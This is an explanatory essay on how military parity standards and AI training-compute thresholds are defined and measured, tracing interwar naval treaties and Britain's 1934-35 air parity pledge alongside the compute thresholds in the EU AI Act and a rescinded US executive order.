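# Military parity and AI compute thresholds: how they are defined, measured and abandoned

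## What parity and compute thresholds are

Military parity is a declared equality of strength between rivals. A compute threshold is an amount of computing, or a machine speed, above which the law places duties or prohibitions on those who build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments use parity to put a number on fighting power and compute thresholds to put a number on the danger of an AI model, neither of which they can observe directly. Such numbers are hard to defend. On 10 March 1938, a member of Parliament asked the British Prime Minister, Neville Chamberlain, whether the country had reached air parity. Chamberlain answered that nobody could define the term without misleading, according to Hansard (1938), the record of parliamentary debates.

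### Parity, superiority, sufficiency and stability

Two forces are equal only in some respect, so a claim of parity needs a unit of account. This is what the parties count when they compare or limit their strength, such as tons of warship, aircraft or missile launchers. The claim also needs a counting rule, an agreed convention for which items to include and how much each one counts. Captain Harold Balfour asked for such a rule eight days before Chamberlain's reply. His question (Hansard, 1938) was about parity in first-line strength, meaning aircraft in operational squadrons, excluding reserves and training machines, and he wanted "first-line" defined the same way for every country.

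Even a careful count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. In the defence debate of 7 March 1938, Chamberlain objected that first-line strength left out reserves, factories, raw materials, the quality of the aircraft and the training of the crews (Hansard, 1938). He added that equal tonnage and gun power were not a complete measure even for battleships. He was right, but a government that takes all these factors into account no longer has a single number to announce.

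Several other standards are related to parity. Superiority means having more than the rival on the chosen measure, by any amount. A fixed ratio specifies how much more. At five to three, if one state has 500,000 tons of warships, its rival may have 300,000. Parity is a ratio of one to one. Sufficiency means having enough for one's own purpose, whatever the rival has. Stability depends on how tempted each state is to strike first in a crisis, and it can be high or low at any level of arms.

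In 1969, President Richard Nixon described the goal of American nuclear policy as "sufficiency" rather than superiority over the Soviet Union, which earlier presidents had promised. Michael Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *Sufficiency* (2013) that the new administration could not expect Soviet negotiators to accept American superiority, but could not drop that goal without angering the critics of arms talks. In the American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference* (1969), Nixon argued that parity does not rule out war, because wars usually occur when each side believes it has a chance to win, and that superiority gives the weaker side a strong incentive to arm.

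Five months later the National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969) gave the word four parts:

- high confidence that American forces could retaliate well enough to deter a surprise attack on them;
- no incentive for the Soviet Union to strike first in a crisis;
- the ability to stop the Soviet Union from causing significantly more deaths and industrial damage than it would itself suffer;
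- defences that would limit the damage from small attacks or accidental launches.

The criterion on deaths and damage compares the two sides, although a standard of "enough" should not need a comparison. The ability to retaliate also depends on the rival, because the number of weapons that survive an attack depends on the attacker. Nixon's wider policy also set something like a ceiling. According to *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*, it called for forces that the Soviet Union could not reasonably see as a threat to disarm it. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, said that "sufficiency" was a good word for speeches but otherwise meant nothing, according to Arms Control Wonk. That seems too harsh on the criteria about surviving an attack, which planners can at least test by calculation.

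The reasoning behind those criteria was about a decade old. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that matching the enemy's bombers and rockets does not deter, because deterrence depends on being able to strike back after an attack. He estimated that if ten bombers in strong shelters at ten separate places faced an enemy with ten thousand missiles, the chance of any one bomber surviving would be about one in a million. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on the same problem, explains in the foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013) that the word "stable" came from elementary physics, where a stable equilibrium recovers from a disturbance. In the same book, Gerson warns that stability has never had an accepted definition or an agreed measure. He also gives a reason to doubt that superiority makes a country feel safe. In 1951 the United States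 had 428 atomic weapons to the Soviet Union's 25, and American officials still feared a surprise attack.

### Equal numbers, unequal safety

A hypothetical example shows how these ideas differ. Countries A and B each have 100 missiles in silos, and each believes that 50 surviving missiles would be enough to deter the other. Either can strike first by firing one missile at every enemy silo. A's missiles destroy their targets 80% of the time, and B's 40%. The two countries are at parity by count, but A would expect to keep 60 missiles after an attack and B only 20, so only A has a secure deterrent.

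If B strengthens its silos until A's missiles also succeed only 40 times in 100, each side would keep 60 missiles. Both countries are then secure, even though A's missiles are still more accurate. If B instead leaves its silos alone and buys guidance as good as A's, the forces are equal in number and quality, but each side would keep only 20 missiles.

*The Strategic Nuclear Balance during the Cold War* contains a rough formula for the danger, (D1 − D2) × (d1 − d2). D1 is the damage one side could do by striking first, and D2 is the damage it could do after being struck first. d1 and d2 are the same quantities for its rival. The last column below shows the formula's result, using usable missiles as a proxy for damage.

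| Case | A keeps | B keeps | Secure | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's missiles more accurate | 60 | 20 | A only | 40 × 80 = 3,200 |
| B strengthens its silos | 60 | 60 | both | 40 × 40 = 1,600 |
| B matches A's accuracy | 20 | 20 | neither | 80 × 80 = 6,400 |

The most complete parity gets the worst score. The formula's weakness is that it gives zero whenever one side's force would survive intact, no matter how exposed the other side is.

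The level at which two sides are equal also matters. In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) supposes that a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. To leave a force of 200 with fewer than 100, an attacker must fire just over 200 missiles. Against 400 it needs more than 800, because it has to destroy three quarters of them, and against 800 it needs more than 2,400. An attacker with equal numbers is therefore only a few missiles short at 200 each, but has less than a third of what it needs at 800 each. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprinted essay from 1960, Schelling (2005) concludes that whether a limit makes war less likely has little to do with whether it means more weapons or fewer.

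### Counting computation

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and subjects whatever exceeds it to more scrutiny. Such rules are common. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets, for example, face closer supervision than smaller ones. The best-known AI thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set one at 10^26.

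The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a basic arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A total in FLOP measures the amount of work done, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a machine's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at full speed for a week (604,800 seconds), it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A thousand such chips would need slightly more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and longer in practice, because chips do not run at their rated speed during training.

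Laws can use either measure. A threshold in total FLOP applies to a particular model. The American order also required owners of computing clusters above a certain capacity per second to report them, whatever the clusters were being used for.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the European threshold of 10^25. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing would cost roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, on optimistic assumptions about rental prices. They also reported that the compute behind notable models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so the two thresholds were less than two years of growth apart. Heim and Koessler do not worry much about the exact method of measurement, because an error of a few per cent matters little when the quantity quadruples every year.

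Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model, under some rule about which stages count. Training adjusts the model, a very large set of numerical values, in response to data. Inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model. The thresholds in law mostly concern training. A limit on training compute does not count inference, and Bommasani and colleagues point to a growing shift of computing from training to inference.

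Regulators chose training compute largely because developers can estimate it before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data. Developers also have a commercial reason to get the estimate right, because training is expensive. What a model can do can't be tested until it exists, and its number of users is unknown until after release. Bommasani and colleagues call the point at which a quantity can be known its determination time, and it limits what a law can require. For example, a regulator that wants a company to protect a model from theft during training cannot make that duty depend on a test done afterwards.

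Outsiders can also check compute to some extent. The company that rents out the chips can see how heavily a customer uses them without learning how the model works. However, Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk, but each of these relationships is loose. Heim and Koessler therefore favour using the threshold as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and basing most decisions about safeguards on the results.

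### Comparisons and fixed lines

Military parity is a comparison between two sides, so it can change when either side's forces change. If two countries have equal air forces and one adds fifty aircraft, the other loses parity without having done anything. Most compute thresholds are fixed numbers that apply to everyone. A company that used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model is above the European threshold regardless of what its competitors are training.

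Parity and compute thresholds therefore tend to go wrong in different ways. A government that aims at parity has to estimate the strength of a foreign rival that may be hiding it, and its own buildup gives the rival a reason to build more. A regulator with a fixed compute threshold needs figures only from companies under its own law, and the threshold doesn't push them to outbuild one another. The threshold instead goes out of date, because as computing gets cheaper and training runs grow, many smaller developers will cross a line that only the largest once did.

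Some limits combine features of parity and compute thresholds. A relative threshold, for example, moves with the frontier. If the threshold is one tenth of the largest training run so far, a record of 5 × 10^26 operations sets it at 5 × 10^25. A new record of 2 × 10^27 raises it to 2 × 10^26, and a developer at 10^26 is no longer covered because someone else trained a larger model. Heim and Koessler find a hint of this in the AI Act, which refers to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. On their reading, the Act refers to a moving group, and the fixed number of operations would have to change with it.

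A treaty limit on compute would combine a threshold with parity in another way. The number could be fixed, but each state's willingness to respect it would depend on what the other did. Schelling described this mechanism in 1960, when the nuclear powers had stopped testing weapons without a formal agreement. Such an arrangement holds because each side expects that if it stops abstaining, the other will too.

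### Five questions

The same five questions apply to a fleet, a missile force and a training run.

1. What do the parties count? Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, observes that parity deals with military power at the point where it becomes countable. Much of the appeal of training compute is the same, and so is the risk of choosing a quantity because it is easy to count.

2. What goes into the count? Air staffs had to decide about reserve aircraft. For AI models, Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, while a recital of the AI Act also takes in later fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data.

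3. Can the counter see it? Wohlstetter thought a totalitarian state much better placed than a democracy to conceal its forces. Companies can conceal things too: Bommasani and colleagues cite an AI rule in New York that left firms to decide for themselves whether it covered them, with the result that few acknowledged any duty under it.

4. Does the unit keep its meaning as technology improves? Better guidance changes what 100 missiles can do, and better algorithms reduce the compute that a given level of performance requires.

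5. Who may change the number? Either rival can upset parity by building. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers that the law already gives it, whereas a change to a treaty limit would ordinarily need the other side's consent. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to have the power to replace the metric as well as the number, in case operations stop being the right thing to count.

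## Naval parity and the search for a common unit

Before the First World War, Britain aimed for more than naval parity. Under its Two-Power Standard, the Royal Navy had to match the combined strength of the next two largest navies. Like any rule based only on the rank of foreign navies, the standard could require a country to build against its friends. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, gives two reasons why the Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, abandoned it in 1909. The next two navies were by then those of Germany and the United States, and Britain had neither the money nor the shipyards to build against both. It also made little sense to plan for a German-American alliance.

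Germany's defeat removed one rival, but the American and Japanese navies had grown faster than Britain's during the war. In January 1919 Britain had 42 capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster battlecruisers. The United States had 16 and Japan 14, a combined 30, so Britain still met the old standard. Hall estimates that if each country had finished the ships it had authorised, Britain would have had 43 in 1923-24, the United States 35 and Japan 22. Britain would have needed 57 to meet the old standard, and the American ships would have been newer and more heavily armed than the British ones.

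In August 1919 the British cabinet told the navy to shrink towards "the pre-war standard". Hall points out that the phrase could mean the pre-war number of ships or the pre-war margin over the next largest fleet. By October 1921 ministers had settled for a fleet at least equal to any other, which in practice meant parity with the United States.

### The capital ship as the unit

The naval powers met in Washington the following month. The General Board of the US Navy, a committee of admirals that advised the navy secretary, wanted Britain and the United States each to reach 1,000,000 tons of capital ships and Japan to reach 600,000 (Braisted, 1991, *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*). Charles Evans Hughes, the Secretary of State, instead proposed that all three stop building and scrap ships until they reached about half those levels.

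The treaty of February 1922 gave Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. With a few exceptions, the powers would build no capital ships for ten years, and later ones could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. According to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on the naval history site Naval Gazing, Japan had wanted 70% of the American total, which its planners thought enough to win a war in the western Pacific. It accepted 60% in return for a ban on new bases and fortifications in most of that region. Singapore, the nearest port that Britain or the United States could still develop as a naval base, was more than 3,000 miles from Japan.

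Counting capital ships made sense because most naval officers still believed that the battle fleet decided a war at sea. Hall adds that a battle fleet exists mainly to fight or deter another, so two equal fleets can leave both sides reasonably safe. Cruisers are smaller ships that scout for the fleet but also attack or protect merchant shipping. A single raider can occupy many defenders because they have to search the ocean for it.

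If two countries each need twice as many cruisers as the other to feel safe, they cannot both have enough. If one has 20, the other needs 40, and then the first needs 80. The margin a country needs depends on the length of its trade routes, the amount of shipping, the number of bases and the use of convoys. Hall compares trying to calculate it to asking how long a piece of string is. Even for capital ships, tonnage was only a proxy, as Chamberlain told Parliament in 1938.

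Britain refused to set its cruiser strength in proportion to any other navy's, and the treaty set no total for cruisers. It only limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Most cruisers in service at the end of the war displaced between 3,000 and 5,000 tons, but navies soon built new ones to the treaty maximum, much as chipmakers later designed processors to fit export limits. An American naval constructor, Captain A. H. Van Keuren, later called the resulting ship "an artificial type" that gave up too much armour for speed and heavy guns.

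### What a ton included

A limit in tons requires a rule for what to include in a ship's weight, because a warship weighs much more with full tanks than with empty ones. The obvious rule was to include an agreed fraction of each ship's fuel, water, ammunition and provisions. The American delegates objected that their ships had to cross the Pacific and needed far more fuel than ships built for the Mediterranean.

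The delegates therefore adopted standard displacement, the weight of a ship complete and ready for sea, with its crew, guns, ammunition, food, drinking water and stores. The measure excluded fuel and reserve feed water for the boilers, so it described a condition in which no ship ever went to sea.

Suppose an American cruiser needs 3,000 tons of fuel and an Italian one 1,000. If a 10,000-ton limit included fuel, the American designer would have 7,000 tons for everything else and the Italian 9,000. If it excluded fuel, both would have 10,000. Excluding fuel therefore favoured navies that had to operate far from home, above all the American. The two ships would still not be equal, because the American designer would have to find room for larger tanks.

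The powers did not always use the same ton. At Geneva in 1927, the Americans learned that the British had measured their capital ships in "legend" tons, the weight stated in a ship's design papers. Braisted reports that the British battle fleet came to about 604,000 standard tons. The American fleet came to 525,000, so the ratio was about 5.75 to 5.

The United States stretched the rules as well. It could not turn two unfinished battlecruisers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, into effective aircraft carriers within the 33,000 tons the treaty allowed for such conversions. Another clause let navies add 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against air and submarine attack, and the Americans claimed this allowance for the new carriers. The navy listed them at 33,000 tons for almost their entire careers, although they displaced 36,000.

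Japan exceeded the limits, most flagrantly with its Mogami-class cruisers. Foreign observers could judge a ship's weight roughly from how deep it sat in the water. Naval Gazing suggests that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30% by reporting a false depth, but not much more. Its *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) argues that the limits were still worth having, because it was better to face a cruiser declared at 10,000 tons that actually weighed 12,000 than one that weighed 20,000 and carried 10-inch guns.

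### Geneva: parity at what level?

In 1927 President Calvin Coolidge invited the Washington powers to Geneva to limit their smaller warships. France and Italy declined. Britain and the United States both said they accepted parity with each other, but they disagreed about the level and what to count.

The Americans measured cruiser strength in tons, and proposed 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain, with three fifths of that for Japan. The British counted ships instead, and wanted 70. The Admiralty reckoned it needed 45 cruisers to protect trade, of which 12 would be refitting or refuelling at any moment. The other 33 would provide about one cruiser for every 2,500 miles of an 80,000-mile network of trade routes. Another 25 would serve with the fleet, at five cruisers for every three battleships.

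The Admiralty then worked out other countries' needs by the same method. It allotted trade-protection cruisers roughly according to how much merchant shipping each country had at sea on 1 April 1926 and how far it was travelling. Hall gives the results:

| Country | With the fleet | Protecting trade | Total cruisers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Britain | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| United States | 25 | 22 | 47 |
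| Japan | 15 | 6 | 21 |

The formula made British superiority look like equal treatment, but the Admiralty had already settled on 45 for itself as an absolute minimum. In 1929 French officials produced a similar index of naval needs, which combined area of territory, length of coast and length of communications. It gave Britain 10, the United States 4.2, France 3, Japan 1.6 and Italy 1. France was resisting an Italian demand for parity and could use the index to claim three times Italy's strength. Neither formula was absurd, but each country had chosen the factors on which it scored well.

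The two navies also wanted different ships. The United States had few overseas bases and preferred large cruisers with long range and 8-inch guns. Britain had many bases and little money, and preferred numerous ships of about 6,000 tons with 6-inch guns. The Americans would not accept a total above 400,000 tons, enough for 40 of the largest cruisers. That total would have allowed 70 British ships an average of only 5,700 tons each.

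Hugh Gibson, the chief American delegate, would not discuss numbers of ships until the two sides had agreed on total tonnage, but William Bridgeman, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, insisted on securing his 70 ships first. The General Board also doubted that equal navies would mean equal power at sea, because Britain had bases around the world and five times as many large merchant ships suitable for conversion into cruisers as the United States.

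Hall is sceptical of the British case. Submarines, not surface raiders, had threatened Britain with starvation during the war, and destroyers were more useful against them than cruisers. Britain had also laid down thirteen 10,000-ton cruisers since 1922, which made its campaign against the type look suspicious. Nor had Britain firmly accepted parity. Admiral David Beatty, the professional head of the navy, ruled out parity in every class of ship, and Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, publicly rejected "mathematical parity" after the conference failed. In February 1929 Congress approved fifteen more cruisers.

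### The yardstick of 1929

Two months later Gibson suggested that negotiators compare cruisers by a "yardstick", a formula that took account of displacement, age and gun calibre. A small number of large, modern American ships might then equal a greater tonnage of smaller and older British ones. Gibson told a British official that the formula was ready in the President's safe, but the navy had not yet begun work on it.

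A formula of this kind starts with a ship's tonnage and reduces it for age and smaller guns. Rear Admiral Hilary Jones, the navy's leading specialist on arms limitation, rated a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, because the smaller gun fired faster and was just as effective at normal battle ranges. He thought a cruiser at the end of its 20-year life kept 60% of its original value, while the General Board put the figure at 50%.

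For 100,000 tons of 20-year-old cruisers with 6-inch guns, multiplying the factors gives 57,600 tons with Jones's estimate of ageing and 48,000 tons with the Board's. The 9,600-ton difference is almost the tonnage of one new heavy cruiser, and it comes entirely from a disagreement between American naval officers.

The Board's main objection was that the values for age and guns were subjective and that no formula could foresee the conditions of an actual battle. If the government insisted on a yardstick, the Board preferred to leave guns out. In July, Henry Stimson, the new Secretary of State, tried a simpler version that set a ton in one class of ship at 90% of a ton in the next. The Board rejected this too as dangerously arbitrary. It had an interest in doing so, since it feared that a formula would push the navy into building small cruisers, but its objection was still sound because different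 values gave different answers.

Meanwhile the British lowered their demands. Ramsay MacDonald, who became Prime Minister in June, first proposed 60 cruisers and then 50, totalling 339,000 tons. On 11 September President Herbert Hoover summoned the General Board to the White House to settle the American equivalent. The Board wanted 21 heavy cruisers of 10,000 tons, the navy's ten existing light cruisers and eight new ships with 6-inch guns, for a combined total that was also 339,000 tons. Hoover told the admirals to apply a yardstick and produce a lower figure.

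| Basis of comparison | New 6-inch-gun cruisers | American total (tons) | British tons per American ton |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Displacement alone | 8 | 339,000 | 1.00 |
| Displacement and age | 5 | about 315,000 | 1.08 |
| Displacement, age and guns | 4 | about 309,000 | 1.10 |
| Figure sent to London | 5 | 315,000 | 1.08 |

Hoover accepted four as the answer and had Stimson draft a cable to London. The Board protested that it had only done the calculation and had never accepted the formula as a measure of parity. After a second meeting that day, the two sides agreed on five. Each American ton therefore counted for about 1.08 British tons, and gun calibre, the cause of much of the dispute, no longer affected the result. The British could not check any of this because the Americans kept the values in their formulas secret. According to Braisted, Stimson later recalled that Jones had dismissed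 the yardstick as camouflage.

Hall, following the historian David Carlton, concludes that the yardstick was a way of justifying a settlement and not a basis for one. The record mostly supports him. As early as June, Gibson had suggested that each side state its minimum needs, after which the yardstick could be "made to fit in with the result thus achieved". In July, when British cruisers built, building and authorised came to 402,800 tons and American ones to about 300,000, Stimson admitted that no yardstick was likely to bridge the gap. MacDonald closed it by agreeing to accept fewer ships. The yardstick did have some effect, though, because it gave Hoover a means of getting his own admirals to concede 24,000 tons.

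In December 1929 the naval journalist Hector Bywater used the American yardstick to claim that the British navy was much weaker than the American navy in every category except small cruisers, according to Press Association's *Powers Navy Strength*. American supporters of a bigger navy had been saying that their own navy was the weaker one.

In October, *The Formula of Parity* (1929), in the British weekly The Spectator, had already called this kind of parity "a fiction", but added that this did not matter. If countries honoured the recent pact renouncing war, their exact relative strengths would be of no concern. Taken literally, this argument implies that no naval treaty was needed, since the countries were certain to keep the peace. It works better for two countries that were unlikely to fight but were quarrelling over status. Hall finds that the language of parity allowed Britain to give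 up naval supremacy to the United States with little friction and little public recognition that it had done so.

### The London treaty and the end of the limits

When the powers met in London in January 1930, Britain and the United States still disagreed about how many heavy cruisers the Americans should have. The General Board wanted 21, and MacDonald would accept only 18. He was worried about Japan, which wanted 70% of the American number. If the Americans had 23, as they had earlier planned, Japan could claim 16, one more than Britain's 15. If they had 18, it could claim only 13.

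The Americans accepted 18. The treaty set these limits on cruisers:

| Country | Heavy cruisers (ships) | Light cruisers (tons) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Britain | 15 | 192,200 |
| United States | 18 | 143,500 |
| Japan | 12 | 100,450 |

Guns larger than 6.1 inches distinguished heavy cruisers from light ones. The negotiators had settled the dispute over whether to count ships or tons by using both. Britain and the United States also accepted equal limits of 150,000 tons for destroyers and 52,700 tons for submarines. The powers extended the ban on new battleships by five years, and Britain, the United States and Japan cut their battle fleets to 15, 15 and 9 ships respectively.

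The treaty set an exchange rate between heavy and light cruisers without using the yardstick. Hoover (1930), in *Statement About the London Naval Conference*, explained that the United States could have 18 heavy cruisers and about 323,000 tons of cruisers in all, or copy Britain's mix of types and have 339,000 tons. At 10,000 tons each, giving up three heavy cruisers would have allowed about 45,500 more tons of light ones, or about 15,200 tons per ship. On Jones's gun factor, a new heavy cruiser was worth only about 10,400 tons of light cruisers. In September Stimson had spoken of exchanging three heavy cruisers for perhaps four light ones, or about 9,300 tons per heavy ship, and in January the American delegation's plan put the figure at about 11,700. The guns had not changed in those seven months, so the increase probably reflected Britain's wish to see as few heavy cruisers as possible.

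Hoover announced that the agreed fleets of about 1,136,000 tons each were some 364,000 tons below the level discussed at Geneva. His baseline was a fleet that nobody had built. He expected a considerable net reduction in the world's actual tonnage, but acknowledged that some navies would have to build in some categories to reach their new limits.

Japan did better in London than in Washington, receiving two thirds of the American number of heavy cruisers and 70% of the light cruiser tonnage. Admiral William Pratt, the American delegation's chief naval adviser, accepted this because he did not expect Congress to pay for a fleet large enough to keep the old 5:3 ratio by 1936. Every member of the General Board testified against the treaty. France and Italy stayed out of the cruiser limits. Italy had offered to accept any total, however low, as long as no other continental European power exceeded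 it, but France would not concede equality.

Both treaties ran only to the end of 1936. When the powers met again in London in 1935, Japan proposed abolishing battleships and aircraft carriers and demanded full equality in cruisers and smaller ships. Britain and the United States refused to change the ratio, and the Japanese delegation withdrew. The terms Japan rejected were generous for the size of its economy. Naval Gazing notes that Japan's economy was about 18% the size of America's, yet the Washington treaty had given it 60% of America's capital ship tonnage.

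Without Japan, the remaining powers gave up limits on total tonnage. Their 1936 treaty restricted only individual ships, capping cruisers at 8,000 tons and battleship guns at 14 inches, and required governments to tell one another what they planned to build. The gun limit would return to 16 inches unless all five Washington powers signed by April 1937. The signatories could also exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty did so first.

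## British air parity with Germany, from pledge to abandonment

The British government promised air parity with Germany in March 1934 and gave up the term four years later. The promise was not based on a treaty, so there was no agreed unit for measuring air strength, like the standard ton the naval powers used for warships. Germany also published no figures for the air force it was secretly building, which the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden after the First World War.

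### The pledge of March 1934

On 8 March 1934 the House of Commons debated the year's spending on the air force. Sir Philip Sassoon, the junior air minister, asked for a net increase of £135,000 and offered four new squadrons, according to Hansard (1934). He said Britain must have parity in the air, "howsoever that parity may be attained". Britain could build up to other countries' level or persuade them to come down, and the government had recently proposed smaller, equal air forces to the main European powers. Winston Churchill, then out of office, replied that Britain was at best the fifth air power and had half the strength of France.

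Stanley Baldwin answered for the government. He was Lord President of the Council and led the Conservatives, the largest party in Ramsay MacDonald's coalition. He promised to keep working for an international agreement. If that failed, he said, any British government would ensure that "in air strength and air power" the country was no longer inferior to any other "within striking distance of our shores".

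Baldwin didn't specify a unit of account, a counting rule, a date or a rival country. The House was worried about Germany, but France had far more aircraft at the time, so the pledge, read literally, committed Britain to matching France, a friendly country. Even "striking distance" was uncertain, because it depends on aircraft type and weather. A month later Robert Boothby, a Conservative member, asked the government to adopt a "one-Power standard" for the air force. MacDonald replied that he had nothing to add to Baldwin's statement, according to Hansard (1934).

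The reasons for wanting parity were clearer than its definition. Baldwin feared that one country would try to win a war at the outset with a "knock-out blow" from the air, and argued that this would have little chance of success against an equal. Churchill thought equality would also make countries keep agreements to restrict bombing, since neither side could gain by breaking them. In the same debate Colonel Josiah Wedgwood, a Labour member, warned that a surprise attack on airfields and fuel tanks could destroy an air force before it took off. If he was right, equal numbers would not prevent a knock-out blow, for the same reason that equal numbers of vulnerable missiles do not make two countries secure.

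### First-line strength and total strength

In July 1934 the government announced about 42 more squadrons over five years. *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, a chapter of the official history of the Royal Air Force (RAF), calls this programme mostly "for the shop-window". Nearly all of it went into first-line aircraft, with only £1.2 million over five years for reserves. A committee of ministers had advised that merely announcing a large increase would deter Germany. Squadrons served that purpose better than spare aircraft did, because foreign governments and newspapers counted squadrons.

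Countries did not all count aircraft in the same way. When the United States announced several hundred new aircraft, it included reserves, training machines and replacements for old types. According to Hansard (1935), people compared this total with the 500 or so first-line aircraft in the new British squadrons, which made the British programme look smaller than it was.

On 28 November 1934 Churchill told the Commons that the secret German air force was rapidly approaching equality with Britain's. If both countries kept to their existing programmes, he said, the German force would be at least as strong as Britain's within a year, nearly 50% stronger by the end of 1936 and nearly twice as strong in 1937. Germany also had 200 to 300 fast civil aircraft that mechanics could convert into bombers within hours.

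Baldwin replied with two estimates of the total number of German military aircraft, 600 and just under 1,000, and said the true figure probably lay between them. For Britain he gave first-line strength, which was 880 aircraft at home and overseas. Of these, 560 were in the United Kingdom, where part-time and reserve squadrons had another 127. According to Hansard (1934), he explained the difference between the two kinds of figure at some length and said that Britain had far more aircraft behind the first line, but he would not say how many.

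Baldwin then claimed that Germany's real strength was less than half of Britain's strength in Europe. For this to be true, Britain needed more than 1,200 aircraft in Europe if Germany had 600, and more than 2,000 if Germany had 1,000. Britain had only 687 first-line aircraft at home, so the claim depended on reserves that Baldwin had declined to disclose. When a member asked whether "Europe" included the Mediterranean, Baldwin first replied that most people thought so, then said he had meant aircraft stationed in the United Kingdom.

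Baldwin also played down the German civil aircraft. He said France spent about £1.25 million a year on subsidies that kept 185 airliners of various types flying, and that the same money would have maintained 15 squadrons with 180 purpose-built warplanes. This is a good argument against buying airliners to use as bombers, but cost was irrelevant to Churchill's question, which was how many bombers Germany could put into the air.

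Baldwin ended with a second pledge, that the government would accept no position of inferiority to any future German air force. He had now named Germany as the rival, but he still had not specified how to measure the two countries' air strength.

### Hitler's claim and Baldwin's admission

In March 1935 Adolf Hitler told Sir John Simon, the Foreign Secretary, that Germany had reached air parity with Britain. Simon repeated this to the Commons on 3 April, according to Hansard (1935). German officials later explained that Hitler had meant 800 to 850 first-line aircraft.

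The official history rejects the claim. In December 1934 the German air force had at most 584 operational aircraft, and German factories were producing about 200 aircraft a month, including trainers and civil aircraft. Three months' production would have added about 600. For Germany to have more than 1,000 operational aircraft by March 1935, over two thirds of the new ones would have had to be operational types, which the history considers inconceivable. No German record of the force's strength between December 1934 and August 1938 is known, so the limit of 1,000 is an inference, though a reasonable one. The RAF had at least 3,000 operational aircraft in March 1935, including reserves.

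These figures support opposite conclusions, depending on which British total goes with the German one:

| German aircraft, March 1935 | British aircraft | German strength as a share of British |
|---|---|---:|
| 1,000 operational, at most | 880 first-line, home and overseas | up to 114% |
| 1,000 operational, at most | 3,000 operational with reserves, at least | 33% or less |
| 800–850 first-line, as Germany claimed | 880 first-line, home and overseas | 91–97% |
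| 800–850 first-line, as Germany claimed | 687 first-line, at home | 116–124% |

The British first-line figures are from November 1934 and the others are from March 1935, but four months of British expansion would not change the pattern. The first row compares Germany's total with only part of the British force, which puts Germany ahead. When totals are compared, as in the second row, Germany has a third of British strength or less. According to the official history, Hitler probably made the comparison in the first row, though it does not rule out that he lied.

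The Air Staff, the RAF's senior planners, maintained that the RAF was still considerably stronger, and according to the history, they were right. The Cabinet believed Hitler, so the politicians wanted to expand faster than the airmen did. The Air Staff feared that a rush would fill the squadrons with outdated aircraft and swamp skilled men with novices. Churchill thought parity had already gone, and in a speech on 2 May he described German ascendancy in the air as "already a fact" (International Churchill Society, 1935).

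Parliament had little information to judge between them. Earl Winterton, a Conservative member, asked for a table of British and German first-line aircraft, with the age of each design. MacDonald declined to give the figures in that form but promised a full statement in the coming debate, according to Hansard (1935).

In his statement on 22 May, Baldwin stood by his figure for German aircraft the previous November but said that his estimate of the future had been "completely wrong", because nobody had known how fast German production was rising. He told the House that the only facts he had came from Hitler, according to Hansard's *Defence Policy* (1935).

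Members admired Baldwin's candour, but the official history calls his confession inaccurate and unnecessary. His forecast had assumed that Germany would not speed up its programme, and Germany had started a new one in January. He had also accepted a rival's boast over his own staff's estimate. This criticism seems fair, although the assumption had made the forecast nearly useless, because the House needed to know whether Germany would build faster.

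### How an estimate became a target

Hitler had also told Simon that his goal was parity with France. The British government therefore used France's strength as its estimate of Germany's future strength, and made that its own target. Baldwin admitted that it was "always difficult to know what parity is" and that the figure of about 1,500 first-line aircraft involved some guesswork. When Sir Austen Chamberlain, a former Foreign Secretary, asked where the figure came from, Baldwin said it was the French first line, excluding the aircraft in the Far East.

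Time's *GREAT BRITAIN* (1935) gave France 1,700 aircraft, and Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, had spoken of matching France at 2,000 by the end of 1935. Göring's figure would have raised the British target by a third, from 1,500 to 2,000. Churchill repeatedly attacked 1,500 as too low.

A subcommittee of ministers drew up the new programme, Scheme C, in less than ten days, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog. Scheme C provided for 123 squadrons at home with 1,512 first-line aircraft by March 1937. The home force then had about 580, so it would have to grow to more than two and a half times its size in under two years. The Air Staff had proposed a deadline of March 1939. They accepted that Germany might have 1,500 aircraft by 1937 but thought it would need two more years to make them ready for war.

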